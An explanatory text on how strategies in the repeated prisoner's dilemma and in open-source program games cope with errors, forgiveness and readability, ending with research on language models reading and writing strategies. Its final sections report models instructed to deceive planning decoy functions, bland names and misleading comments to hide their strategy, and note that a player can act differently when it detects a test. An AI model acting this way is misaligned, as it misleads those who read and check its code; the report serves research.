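### Wrong moves and misread moves

Alice's mistake was an error of action. She meant to cooperate but defected, and the defection counted towards the score. In an error of perception, Alice cooperates and her move is scored as cooperation, but Bob thinks she defected. Tit for Tat handles both equally badly, since Bob retaliates either way.

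For other strategies, it also matters whether Alice knows that her move went wrong. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a 2005 competition in which each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed and the organisers didn't tell either player when this happened. If Alice's cooperation was reversed, Bob would see her defect without her knowing, and any retaliation would look unprovoked to her.

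### Letting some defections pass

Generous Tit for Tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates. After a defection, it still cooperates with probability g, its generosity. Boerlijst and colleagues credit the idea to Molander in 1985 and to Nowak and Sigmund in 1992, and use g = 1/3. At that level, a mistaken defection leads to two retaliations on average before one player responds to a defection by cooperating. Generosity works for both kinds of error because a player doesn't need to know who was at fault.

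The table shows how much generosity helps in a long game and how much a player who always defects can gain from it. The last two columns don't account for errors.

| Generosity (g) | Two copies, 1% errors | Two copies, 5% errors | Permanent defector's score | Generous player's score against the defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Tit for Tat) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.91 | 2.67 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
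| 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.86 | 2.33 | 0.67 |

When errors are rare, a little generosity brings most of the benefit. Too much gives the other player a reason to defect on purpose. Suppose that Alice is generous, the game is long and errors are rare. Bob could exploit her in two ways:

- **By defecting occasionally.** As against ordinary Tit for Tat, one defection gains Bob T − R and a retaliation costs him R − S, but Alice retaliates only with probability 1 − g. He gains nothing on average if (1 − g)(R − S) ≥ T − R, so g can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.
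- **By defecting every round.** Bob then averages gT + (1 − g)P. This is no more than R if g is at most (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2.

Alice has to deter both, so the largest safe generosity is the smaller of the two limits:

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

With the usual payoffs, occasional defection sets the limit on how often a strategy can forgive. If the temptation payoff T were 3.5, occasional defection would limit forgiveness to a probability of 0.83 and permanent defection would limit it to 0.80, so the limit from permanent defection would apply instead.

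Alice can't be as generous in a shorter game, because it may end before she can punish Bob. If the chance of another round is δ, the first limit becomes 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)). This is about 0.26 when δ is 0.9 and falls to zero when δ is 2/3, where ordinary Tit for Tat only just deters a single defection.

Molander concluded that players can be generous without risking exploitation. This is true in the sense that a self-interested opponent has no reason to defect. But an opponent who always defects anyway averages 2.33 points per round against a player with g = 1/3, who averages only 0.67.

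### Accepting punishment

Contrite Tit for Tat, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, avoids this drawback by tracking who is at fault. Each player is in good or bad standing. Cooperating puts a player in good standing, and defecting without provocation puts them in bad standing. A player is provoked when they are in good standing and the other player is not, and defecting then doesn't harm their standing. A contrite player defects when provoked and otherwise cooperates.

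If Alice and Bob both play this strategy, they recover from her mistake in two rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Cooperates | Defects (mistake) | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Bob | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects (justified) | Cooperates |

Alice accepts Bob's retaliation without answering it, and both return to cooperating. Each scores 5 points over rounds 2 and 3, instead of 6.

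Contrition also makes the threat to retaliate credible, whereas Tit for Tat's threat is not credible in a long game. Bob gets 5 points by retaliating against Alice's mistake and 3 by letting it pass, and Alice cooperates afterwards either way. Boerlijst and colleagues show that contrite Tit for Tat is evolutionarily stable when players make rare errors in carrying out their moves, meaning that no other strategy can invade a population that uses it.

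A permanent defector gets no more from a contrite player than from Tit for Tat. Contrition fails when a player misreads a move. If Alice cooperates in round 2 but Bob thinks she defected, he retaliates in round 3. Alice knows she did nothing wrong, so she retaliates in round 4, and Bob takes this as another unprovoked defection. They keep taking turns to defect, each blaming the other. The same would happen if Alice had defected by accident without knowing it, as in the 2005 competition.

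A contrite player also depends on the other player being contrite. If Alice is contrite and Bob plays ordinary Tit for Tat, they recover from her mistakes but not from his. After Bob defects by accident, Alice retaliates, Bob copies her defection, and she regards this as a new offence. A generous player would eventually let one of Bob's defections pass. This helps explain why *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found that generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to errors, while contrition did even better against players who had.

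### Changing moves after a bad result

Win-stay, lose-shift, also called win-stay, lose-switch or Pavlov, changes its move only after the other player defects. If both players use it, a mistake leads to one round of mutual defection:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Cooperates | Defects (mistake) | Defects | Cooperates |
| Bob | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |

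Alice repeats the defection that earned her 5 points, while Bob, who got 0, switches to defecting. Both then score 1, so both switch back to cooperating. They also recover if Bob misreads a move, but this takes one round longer.

Win-stay, lose-shift barely punishes defection. Alice's mistake earned her 5 + 1 = 6 points over two rounds, the same as she would have scored by cooperating. Since the game might end after the first of those rounds, she would do better on average by defecting on purpose than by cooperating. Against a permanent defector, win-stay, lose-shift changes its move every round, so it cooperates half the time. The defector averages 3 points per round, as much as from mutual cooperation, while win-stay, lose-shift averages 0.5.

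This weakness matters less when defectors are rare. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, found that the strategy did unexpectedly well in simulated populations where new strategies kept appearing and successful ones spread. Wu and Axelrod concluded that it was not robust. Both findings are plausible because, as Boerlijst and colleagues note, win-stay, lose-shift and generous Tit for Tat do very poorly among defectors and need another strategy to establish cooperation first.

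A variant called Prudent Pavlov defects for two rounds after a mistake instead of one. Two copies recover from both kinds of error, and the longer punishment removes the reason to defect on purpose. Defecting now earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points over three rounds, compared with 9 from cooperating. If the game can end early, the punishment is enough when δ, the probability of another round, is above about 0.62.

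Strategies that recover well with copies of themselves may not recover with each other. If win-stay, lose-shift defects by accident against contrite Tit for Tat, the two get stuck in a three-round cycle in which one defects alone, then both defect, then the other defects alone. Each averages 2 points per round until another error breaks the cycle. Boerlijst and colleagues' formula, which also counts the periods of cooperation between these cycles, gives each a long-run average of 2.33.

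Whether a strategy recovers from mistakes also depends on whether the players take turns or move at the same time. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, studied a version of the game in which they take turns. Two win-stay, lose-shift players fail to recover in that version, but two players using Firm But Fair, which defects only after the other player has exploited it, do recover. When both players move at the same time, the win-stay, lose-shift players recover and the Firm But Fair players do not.

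### What forgiveness costs

The table compares how two copies of each strategy handle errors, and how much a permanent defector averages against it in a long game.

| Strategy | Recovers from a wrong move | Recovers from a misread move | Permanent defector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | No | No | 1.00 |
| Contrite Tit for Tat | Yes, if the player knows about it | No | 1.00 |
| Generous Tit for Tat, g = 1/3 | Yes | Yes | 2.33 |
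| Prudent Pavlov | Yes | Yes | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Yes | Yes | 3.00 |

All three strategies that recover from misread moves give points to a permanent defector. To recover after misreading Alice's move as a defection, Bob has to start cooperating again even though, as far as he can tell, she has done nothing to make up for it. A rule that lets him do this also leads him to cooperate with some players who really are defecting.

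Forgiveness restores cooperation after a mistake if more rounds remain, but it also lets defectors exploit the forgiving player. A player who forgives a Tit for Tat player's mistake immediately gives up 2 points, which only renewed cooperation in later rounds can make up for. In a last round, the forgiving player would lose those points for nothing, so generosity between programs that play only once would need a different justification.

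### Tournaments with random errors

Harper and colleagues reran their tournament of 176 strategies with a 5 percent chance of reversing each move. The best average score fell from 2.96 points a round to 2.57. Tit for Tat and every version of generous Tit for Tat finished outside the top fifteen, which suggests that a fixed level of generosity is not enough to do well against varied opponents.

The winner was Au and Nau's Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), which tries to work out whether a defection was an accident. It records how the opponent responds to each combination of moves and looks for responses that never vary. If the opponent has always cooperated after mutual cooperation, for example, DBS treats a sudden defection as a possible accident and keeps playing as if the opponent hadn't changed. If the new behaviour persists over the next few rounds, DBS updates its record and responds to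 the change. Tit for Tat, by contrast, retaliates at once because it considers only the opponent's last move.

DBS loses a few points when an opponent really has started defecting, but it avoids many needless rounds of retaliation. Au and Nau attribute its success partly to the clarity that Axelrod recommended, because an accident is easier to spot when the opponent follows a simple pattern. In the 2005 competition, their best version came third of 165 programs, behind two whose teammates had given up points to help them.

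The next two places in Harper and colleagues' tournament went to a neural network and a finite-state machine that they had trained in games with errors. The lookup table that won when there were no errors dropped out of the top fifteen. Harper and colleagues suggest that two recent rounds don't provide enough information when errors are mixed with deliberate defections, apologies and retaliation.

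These results don't show that more forgiveness is always better. DBS did not win at a 1 percent error rate, at least with its standard settings. Spiteful Tit for Tat, which defects forever once its opponent has defected twice in a row, came ninth at 5 percent. It came second in Glynatsi and Knight's 5,661 tournaments with error rates below 50 percent, and grim trigger came fourth. However, error rates in those tournaments averaged about 25 percent. At that rate, even two generous players with g = 1/3 would cooperate only 62.5 percent of the time, so forgiveness can preserve much less cooperation.

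## Do programs that misread each other need generosity?

A program that mistakes a cooperator for a defector in a single game has no later round in which to make up for it. The mistake can arise in several ways:

- The proof is longer than the budget. DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent does. If the shortest proof has 1,001 characters and the budget is 1,000, DUPOC defects against a cooperator.
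- The program guesses wrong. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A program that can't afford to run the network either would have to guess what it will do.
- A simulation uses different random numbers from the real game. If the opponent cooperates 90 percent of the time, the simulation shows cooperation and the real program defects in 9 percent of games. The reverse happens in another 9 percent.
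- Time runs out. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second and copies the result. If the simulation takes longer, BudgetBot defects.

Simulating an opponent with different random numbers is the least harmful of these mistakes, because the simulated program still cooperates exactly as often as the real one. The other mistakes make an opponent look more or less cooperative than it is.

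### How one misreading spreads

Grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs play each other for only one round, but each real move depends on a chain of simulations, and a misreading anywhere in the chain affects every program above it.

Suppose Alice's program runs Bob's, which runs a second copy of Alice's, and that copy cooperates outright. If the simulated copy of Bob's program misreads this as a defection, it defects, and Alice's real program reads that defection correctly and copies it. A second misreading would cancel the first, so Alice's program defects whenever its chain contains an odd number of misreadings. Errors between two Tit for Tat players work the same way.

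Let η be the probability that a program reads a simulated move the wrong way round, and let x be the probability that grounded FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. The simulated copy also cooperates with probability x, so

x = ε + (1 − ε)[(1 − η)x + η(1 − x)].

Solving for x gives

x = [ε + (1 − ε)η] / [1 − (1 − ε)(1 − 2η)].

With one misreading in every 100, each program cooperates 86 percent of the time when ε is 0.05 and 67 percent when ε is 0.01. A smaller ε protects the program better against defectors, but it also lengthens the average chain from 19 simulations to 99, which creates more chances for a misreading. As ε approaches 0, the cooperation rate approaches one half, which is also the long-run rate between two Tit for Tat players who make errors.

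Errors can also be one-way. Suppose 1 percent of simulations crash and the program treats each crash as a defection, but never mistakes a defection for cooperation. A second error then cannot cancel the first, and the formula becomes x = ε/[1 − (1 − ε)(1 − η)]. Cooperation is 84 percent when ε is 0.05 and 50 percent when ε is 0.01, and it approaches zero as ε does.

Both calculations assume that misreadings are independent, so a bug that recurred in every simulation would have different effects. If computers run the code faithfully and have enough time, η is zero and no misreadings occur.

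### Adding generosity

Generous Tit for Tat solves this problem in the repeated game by sometimes cooperating after a defection. Grounded FairBot can do the same by cooperating with probability g when it reads a simulated defection. It then defects only if it didn't cooperate outright, read a defection and didn't forgive it. Let r = (1 − ε)(1 − g), the chance that it answers a defection with a defection. Its probability of defecting against a copy is

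rη / [1 − r(1 − 2η)].

With ε = 0.05, g = 0.25 and η = 0.01, r is 0.7125 and this probability is 2.4 percent. Generosity therefore raises cooperation from 86 percent to about 98 percent. It works just as well against errors that go only one way.

Too much generosity makes defection profitable. Ignoring errors, the condition for deterring an occasional defection is the same as for ordinary grounded FairBot, except that the program now retaliates with probability r instead of 1 − ε:

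(1 − ε)(1 − g) ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

When ε is 0.05, g can be at most 0.298. As ε falls to 0, the limit rises to 1/3, the same as for generous Tit for Tat in a long game. Errors lower the limit slightly because the program misses some defections it should answer. With one misreading in 100, r has to be at least 0.678 and g can be at most 0.286.

ε and g affect the result only through r, so a programmer can get the same result without generosity by choosing a larger ε. The table compares four versions of the program with one misreading in 100.

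| ε | g | Average program runs | Chance of cooperating with a copy | A copy's score | CooperateBot's score | DefectBot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 100 | 67% | 2.557 | 2.970 | 1.080 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 20 | 86% | 2.843 | 2.972 | 1.238 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 20 | 98% | 2.976 | 2.979 | 2.179 |
| 0.2875 | 0 | 3.5 | 98% | 2.976 | 2.979 | 2.179 |

The last two programs behave alike, but the one with the larger ε is almost six times as fast because it skips the simulations whose results the generous program would ignore. Tit for Tat players need a separate rule for generosity because they can't choose how likely the game is to continue, but whoever writes a grounded FairBot chooses ε, which also determines how forgiving the program is.

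In every row, CooperateBot scores more against the program than a copy of the program does. A copy sometimes defects because of a misreading, and the other program may detect this and defect too. CooperateBot never sets off this retaliation. Two copies are therefore not quite a program equilibrium when there are errors, because either author could gain by submitting CooperateBot instead. The gain is 0.129 points when ε is 0.05 and g is 0, but only 0.003 when g is 0.25. The switch would also be risky, since DefectBot scores 5 against CooperateBot.

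Forgiveness costs most against real defectors. Raising g from 0 to 0.25 lowers the program's own score against DefectBot from 0.94 to 0.71.

### Running out of time

Suppose two grounded FairBots defect if their simulations take more than 100 program runs. A chain of simulations exceeds this limit with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰, which is 37 percent when ε is 0.01 and 0.6 percent when ε is 0.05. Here too, a larger ε prevents most of the mistakes.

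The programs could instead cooperate when time runs out. Two copies would then always cooperate, but an opponent could waste time on purpose and then defect. One entrant in the 2013 tournament for programs with visible source code used delay against its opponents, waiting nine seconds before each defection. A reader of *A failed solution* suggests giving each program a fixed number of computing steps, some of which it can pass on to the programs it simulates. Every program would then stop, but if a simulation used up its steps, the program running it would still have no prediction of its opponent's move.

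A timeout can also hurt the other player. *A failed solution* describes a program meant to avoid nested simulations by editing a copy of its opponent's code. Wherever the opponent would simulate the program, the edited code assumes that the program cooperates. The program then cooperates if the edited code can't defect.

BudgetBot passes this check because, without the simulation, its code runs too quickly to time out. In the real game, BudgetBot has to run the simulation, and it defects if this takes more than a second. If that happens, the program that checked it scores 0 and BudgetBot scores 5, even though BudgetBot was written to return cooperation. The check correctly established what BudgetBot does when it expects cooperation, but didn't test whether the simulation would finish in time for BudgetBot to expect it.

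### What a failed proof search means

When DUPOC fails to find a proof that its opponent cooperates, the opponent may be a defector, or it may be a cooperator whose cooperation takes a longer proof. Duclaux and colleagues distinguish three facts that are easy to confuse:

- No proof of at most k characters shows that the opponent cooperates.
- Some proof of at most k characters shows that the opponent defects.
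- Some proof, of whatever length, shows that the search for a proof of cooperation fails.

If the proof system is sound, either of the last two guarantees the first. The first doesn't guarantee that the opponent defects.

Any particular failed search can be certified, meaning that the system can prove it fails, because there are only finitely many texts of up to k characters to check. But the certificate may be longer than k characters. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot:

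*Search every text of up to k characters for a proof that AntiBot defects against itself. If there is one, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

1. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate, so the proof would be wrong. A sound system has no such proof, so the search fails and AntiBot defects.
2. Suppose k characters were always enough to prove that a search of k characters fails and that the program therefore makes its default move. There would then be a proof of at most k characters that AntiBot defects.
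3. This is the proof that AntiBot was looking for, so its search would have succeeded, which contradicts step 1.

AntiBot is artificial, but DUPOC has the same difficulty when its opponent cooperates only because a search has failed. CupodTrollBot, for instance, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is exactly CUPOD, the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. DUPOC is a different program, so CupodTrollBot's search fails and it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC has to prove that this search fails. If both programs have a budget of k characters, nobody knows whether such a proof fits. If it doesn't, DUPOC defects against a cooperating program and scores 5.

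This leads to what Duclaux and colleagues call the **bounded consistency problem**. A contradiction would let the proof system prove anything, including the statement that CupodTrollBot is looking for. Certifying that the search fails therefore involves showing that no proof within k characters reaches a contradiction. The system can prove this for any particular k, and the length of that proof must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of k. It is not known whether about k characters are enough. Duclaux and colleagues prove that they are if DUPOC finds its proof about CupodTrollBot.

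Nine of the 78 pairings among Duclaux and colleagues' twelve main programs depend on whether the certificates fit. In the population simulations described earlier, they first assumed that the certificates don't fit, so DUPOC defected against two programs that cooperated with it. All 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation. When they assumed instead that the certificates fit, 959 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. More accurate reading did not produce more cooperation here, perhaps because DUPOC spreads faster when it exploits the programs it misreads.

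### What to do after a failed search

If DUPOC also cooperated after some failed searches, DefectBot could exploit it, because a search for proof that DefectBot cooperates also fails.

If DUPOC cooperates with probability g after a failed search, DefectBot scores 1 + 4g, which is at most 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, when g is at most 1/2. This limit is higher than grounded FairBot's because an opponent no longer gains by defecting occasionally. DUPOC can't prove that an opponent that might defect will cooperate, so it responds to that opponent as it does to DefectBot.

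The benefit is small, though. If two of these programs both have budgets that are too small, each cooperates only with probability g. With g = 0.25 they average 1.69 points, compared with 1 for ordinary DUPOCs that fail to find a proof and 3 for those that succeed. The result is no better if only one budget is too small, because that program isn't certain to cooperate and so the other can't prove that it will. In grounded FairBot, forgiving one simulated defection lets all the programs above it in the chain of simulations cooperate, but a failed proof search has no such chain.

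**Using a larger budget** keeps DUPOC unexploitable and can restore full cooperation if both programs' budgets are large enough. But programmers can't tell in advance how much is enough. Duclaux and colleagues' results about which searches fail mostly hold for every budget, while their results about which searches succeed hold only above thresholds they did not calculate. Choosing a very large budget to be safe could require a lot of computation, because DUPOC has to search through possible proofs of up to its full budget. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters would fill around 200,000 pages.

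If CupodTrollBot's budget stays fixed, increasing DUPOC's budget helps, because DUPOC eventually has enough to find the certificate that CupodTrollBot's search fails. If both budgets grow together, the certificate DUPOC needs grows too, and the bounded consistency problem remains.

After a failed search, a program could run a second test by checking whether its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, and cooperate if it does. But *A failed solution* shows that an opponent can recognise this kind of test, because it can see which program it is playing. It can then cooperate with CooperateBot and still defect in the real game. A safer test would simulate the opponent against the program itself, as grounded FairBot does. With ε = 0.05, this would limit DefectBot's score to 1.20, but it would make the program exploitable.

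A second test can also be an extra condition for cooperating. PrudentBot, for example, must also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot before cooperating, so it has another way to misread a cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues built a version that uses the same budget for both proofs. It defects against DUPOC, and even against a copy of itself, unless certificates of failed searches fit within that budget, in which case it cooperates with both.

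PrudentBot can also reject an opponent for being forgiving. Grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only with probability 1 − ε, so Oesterheld lets PrudentBot accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.05, PrudentBot cooperates with grounded FairBot when θ is 0.95 but defects when θ is 0.96. Giving grounded FairBot a generosity of 0.25 lowers its chance of defecting against DefectBot to about 71 percent, so a PrudentBot with θ set to 0.95 would defect against it, and both players would do worse than without the generosity.

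## Is open code as clear as Tit for Tat?

An opponent can learn Tit for Tat's rule in three rounds. Suppose Bob cooperates, then defects, then cooperates again. In round 2 he sees Tit for Tat return his cooperation, and in round 3 he sees it return his defection. He scores 3 + 5 + 0 = 8 points instead of the 9 he would get by cooperating throughout, and Tit for Tat cooperates again in round 4. Bob has learned that he can expect cooperation as long as he cooperates.

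Nobody can run this test in a single game, so Bob's program has to get the same information from the other program's code. For a program, being clear could mean any of these:

- **Its behaviour is easy to infer.** Other people can guess correctly what it will do, from a look at the code or a trial run.
- **Its code is short.**
- **The needed fact is provable.** A proof that fits within the opponent's budget shows whatever the opponent wants to know, usually that the program will cooperate with it.

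Tit for Tat is clear in all these senses, so Axelrod had little reason to separate them. Programs in a single game are often clear in only some of them.

### Short programs can be hard to pin down

Consider this program:

*If every even number from 4 to 10¹⁰⁰ is the sum of two prime numbers, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is such a sum, and computers have confirmed it up to about 4 × 10¹⁸. Almost any mathematician would bet that the program is written to cooperate in the end. But nobody has proved the conjecture, and no computer could check all the cases one by one. DUPOC, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, would therefore almost certainly defect. The program is short and its answer is easy to guess, but the fact that DUPOC needs is out of reach. (With a time limit, the program would never get to move at all.)

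DIMCID is easy to misjudge, even though both the program and the proof of what it does are short. Its inventors wrongly expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against any given program once its budget is large enough, which makes it an elaborate version of DefectBot.

A long program can be easy to check:

*If there is a proof of at most k characters that the opponent cooperates with this program, cooperate and stop. Otherwise, run the 50,000 lines below and do whatever they recommend.*

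If this program meets DUPOC, the argument from Löb's theorem works as it does for two DUPOCs, whatever the 50,000 lines contain. The two programs therefore cooperate when their budgets are large enough. The extra length does use some of the budget, because in Duclaux and colleagues' system a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence has to name the program. At 40 characters a line, this could add about two million characters each time the name appears, which is small compared with a budget of a billion.

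A program can be easy to check for one purpose but impractical to check for another. Anyone hoping to exploit the program would have to study the 50,000 lines, since these determine what it does when it finds no proof.

| Program | Short? | Easy to guess? | Is the needed fact provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program about even numbers | Yes | Yes | No known proof |
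| DIMCID | Yes | No | Yes |
| DUPOC's rule followed by 50,000 lines | No | No | Yes, against DUPOC |
| A large neural network | No | Often, by running it | Usually not |

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No tool can always stop and correctly report whether a given program will cooperate. This follows from **Rice's theorem**, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The same limit applies to every property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack.

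A short argument shows why. Suppose a tester always stops and always knows whether a program cooperates with CooperateBot. Someone could then write this program:

*Run the tester on this program's own source code. If the tester's answer is that this program cooperates with CooperateBot, defect; otherwise cooperate.*

The program does the opposite of the tester's answer, so the tester is wrong about it. The program can refer to its own code using the same quotation trick Howard used for MIRROR. For other properties, a program can imitate either a program that has the property or one that lacks it, whichever makes the tester wrong.

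Program games usually have a time limit. If every program has to move within ten seconds, a tester can run each one for ten seconds and see what it does. But no test can be right about every program and also much faster than the programs it examines, because the contrary program needs only slightly more time than the tester it contradicts. For example, a test that always finishes in one second is wrong about some program that takes a little over a second.

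Rice's theorem allows a tester to be right about a great many programs if it may answer "don't know" about the rest. DUPOC works like this, since a successful search is always right and a failed search leaves the question open. Levine suggests that a program could also use degrees of confidence, and describes a method called logical induction. The method treats its confidence in each unproved statement as a share price, and adjusts the prices so that no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits. A program could use this to estimate how likely the opponent is to cooperate before any proof is found. But the guarantee concerns the long run, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimate is when the program has to move.

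Another way around Rice's theorem is to restrict what programmers can write. Critch and colleagues note that Barasz and colleagues found an algorithm that works out, in finite time, the result of any game between modal agents, which act only on what they can prove about each other. The theorem doesn't apply because the algorithm has to handle only this kind of program.

Authors can also write their programs so that a cruder test classifies them correctly. The simulation-based programs that share a list of random numbers have to determine whether an opponent's move depended on private random numbers. Cooper and colleagues point out that this is undecidable by Rice's theorem, so their programs check whether the opponent read any private numbers. An opponent that reads a private number and then ignores it fails the check, even though the number didn't affect its move. Honest authors can easily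 avoid this by leaving out the instruction that reads the number.

### Running what nobody can read

A neural network computes its output by multiplying and adding a huge number of values, many of which it acquired in training. Usually no part of it corresponds to a line such as "if the opponent cooperates, cooperate", so it is hard to see how to begin a proof about what it will do. Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation partly for this reason. Grounded FairBot can run a network and copy the result without any analysis of how the network works.

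Simulation and proof are closely related. Duclaux and colleagues describe a successful simulation as a concrete proof of what the simulated program does. But that proof can be very long when written out. If a network performs a trillion operations to choose a move, a proof that goes through them one at a time needs at least a trillion characters, a thousand times more than a limit of a billion. A program that simulates the network performs the same trillion operations but doesn't have to search for a proof. Proof takes less computation than simulation only when there is a shortcut, and people rarely know of one for a large network.

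A simulation shows what a program does with one input, while a proof can cover many. One input is enough for grounded FairBot, because it runs the opponent on the same source code that the opponent will read in the real game. Tests on other inputs are less reliable. Duclaux and colleagues note that if an opponent sees only how a player behaves on test inputs, the player can behave differently on every other input without being caught. Such tests deter cheating only if the player can't tell a test from the real interaction.

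A program written in plain English can still be hard to predict. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a program game could be played between language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, using prompts written by people as the programs. The prompt "Cooperate if the other prompt seems fair" is short and easy to read, but its effect depends on the model that interprets it, so the surest way to find out what happens is to run the model.

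### How well do language models read strategies?

The reader can also be a language model. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested models on 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each 23 to 278 lines long, from the same library that Knight and colleagues used. The models had to predict from the code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran each strategy to get the right answer.

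Names and comments can reveal a strategy, so the researchers prepared two harder versions of the test. In the masked version, they removed all comments and replaced the names of the strategies. In the obfuscated version, they also replaced the names of variables and functions with random strings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The researchers told all the models to think step by step except o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering anyway.

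| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that obfuscation had only a minor effect. This is fair for the best models, but the two weakest in the table lost about 10 and 13 points. Step-by-step reasoning mattered more for some models, raising Mistral Small's score on the original code from 40.2 to 79.7 percent.

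The models did worse on the 85 strategies that make random choices, partly because even someone who understood such a strategy perfectly would sometimes give the wrong answer. For example, a strategy that cooperates 90 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of cooperating ten times in a row.

The test also doesn't cover how a program responds to defection, which was half of what made Tit for Tat clear. Tit for Tat, grim trigger and CooperateBot all cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator, so the right answer is "yes" for all three. A model could get a perfect score without identifying that only Tit for Tat and grim trigger punish defection.

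Still, accuracy around this level could support cooperation in a single game. Suppose a program predicts its opponent's move correctly with probability a, whatever the move is, and copies its prediction. An opponent that cooperates scores 3a on average, and one that defects scores 5(1 − a) + a = 5 − 4a. Cooperating scores at least as well as defecting when a ≥ 5/7, or about 71 percent. At 88 percent, cooperating scores 2.64 points on average and defecting scores 1.48.

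This calculation assumes that defectors are no harder to read than other programs. The 239 strategies weren't written to fool a language model. Someone who wanted to exploit the model could test many programs on it and submit one that it misreads.

### What models write when others can read it

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had two copies of the language model Kimi-K2 each write a program that could read the other's current code during play. After the programs played ten rounds, each model could study its opponent's program and the results so far before writing a new one. Each run had ten of these cycles, and each pairing had ten runs.

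The programs played either the repeated prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their colour. Each model had one of three instructions: maximise its score, maximise it while cooperating and avoiding deception, or maximise it using deception where that helped.

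In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and many settled on variants of Tit for Tat. In the Coin Game, they became more complex because they had to deal with positions and movement, though complexity dropped slightly at the end. In both games, the programs used the opponent's code most in the first of the ten stages. After that, they used it much less and relied on the history of play instead.

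The models still responded to each other's programs. Another model, GPT-4o, judged only 9.9 percent of the later programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous one. The models had shifted to reading each other's code when they wrote their own, which wasn't possible at first because there was no earlier program to study.

This is weak evidence that reading code is of little use. Each program had ten rounds to watch its opponent and retaliate, so Tit for Tat was good enough, but a program that moves only once has no history to respond to. Kimi-K2's training data probably also included many descriptions of Tit for Tat, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge.

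### Misleading code

The models told to deceive were the only ones that often wrote programs GPT-4o classed as feints, meaning their main purpose seemed to be to mislead. In one Coin Game, such a model identified its opponent's simple greedy rule and planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best response. To hide this, it proposed a decoy function called "naive_greedy_move", bland names for the parts that carried out the strategy, and a comment describing the method as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic".

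The finished program carried out only part of this plan. It used a few bland names, but it had no decoy or comment, and the loop that predicted the opponent's move was not hidden. GPT-4o was also given the models' private plans when it classified their programs, so its labels are better evidence that the models intended to deceive than that the code would have fooled anyone. The deceptive models didn't score much more than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which higher-scoring types became more common, the plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative models was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

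The length of a program is an especially poor guide to whether it will cooperate. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, as a less brittle version of CliqueBot. The instructions suggested that very short code might deserve cooperation and that long, complex code called for caution, but DefectBot is about as short as a program can be. The resulting programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves. This doesn't show that they recognised similar code, because the instructions also encouraged them to start by cooperating and to fall back on strategies such as Tit for Tat.

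All these models date from 2025 or earlier. There seems to be no published rerun with 2026 models, which would probably be better at both reading and disguising strategies.

### Making cooperation cheap to check

A formal proof protects against misleading code much better than names and comments do, because a computer can check the proof and reject it if it is false. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one, so it makes sense for programmers to find the proof themselves and attach it to their code. Alice doesn't know what Bob's program will look like, but she can prove something general, such as "this program cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate with it". Bob's program then has to supply only the part of the proof about itself.

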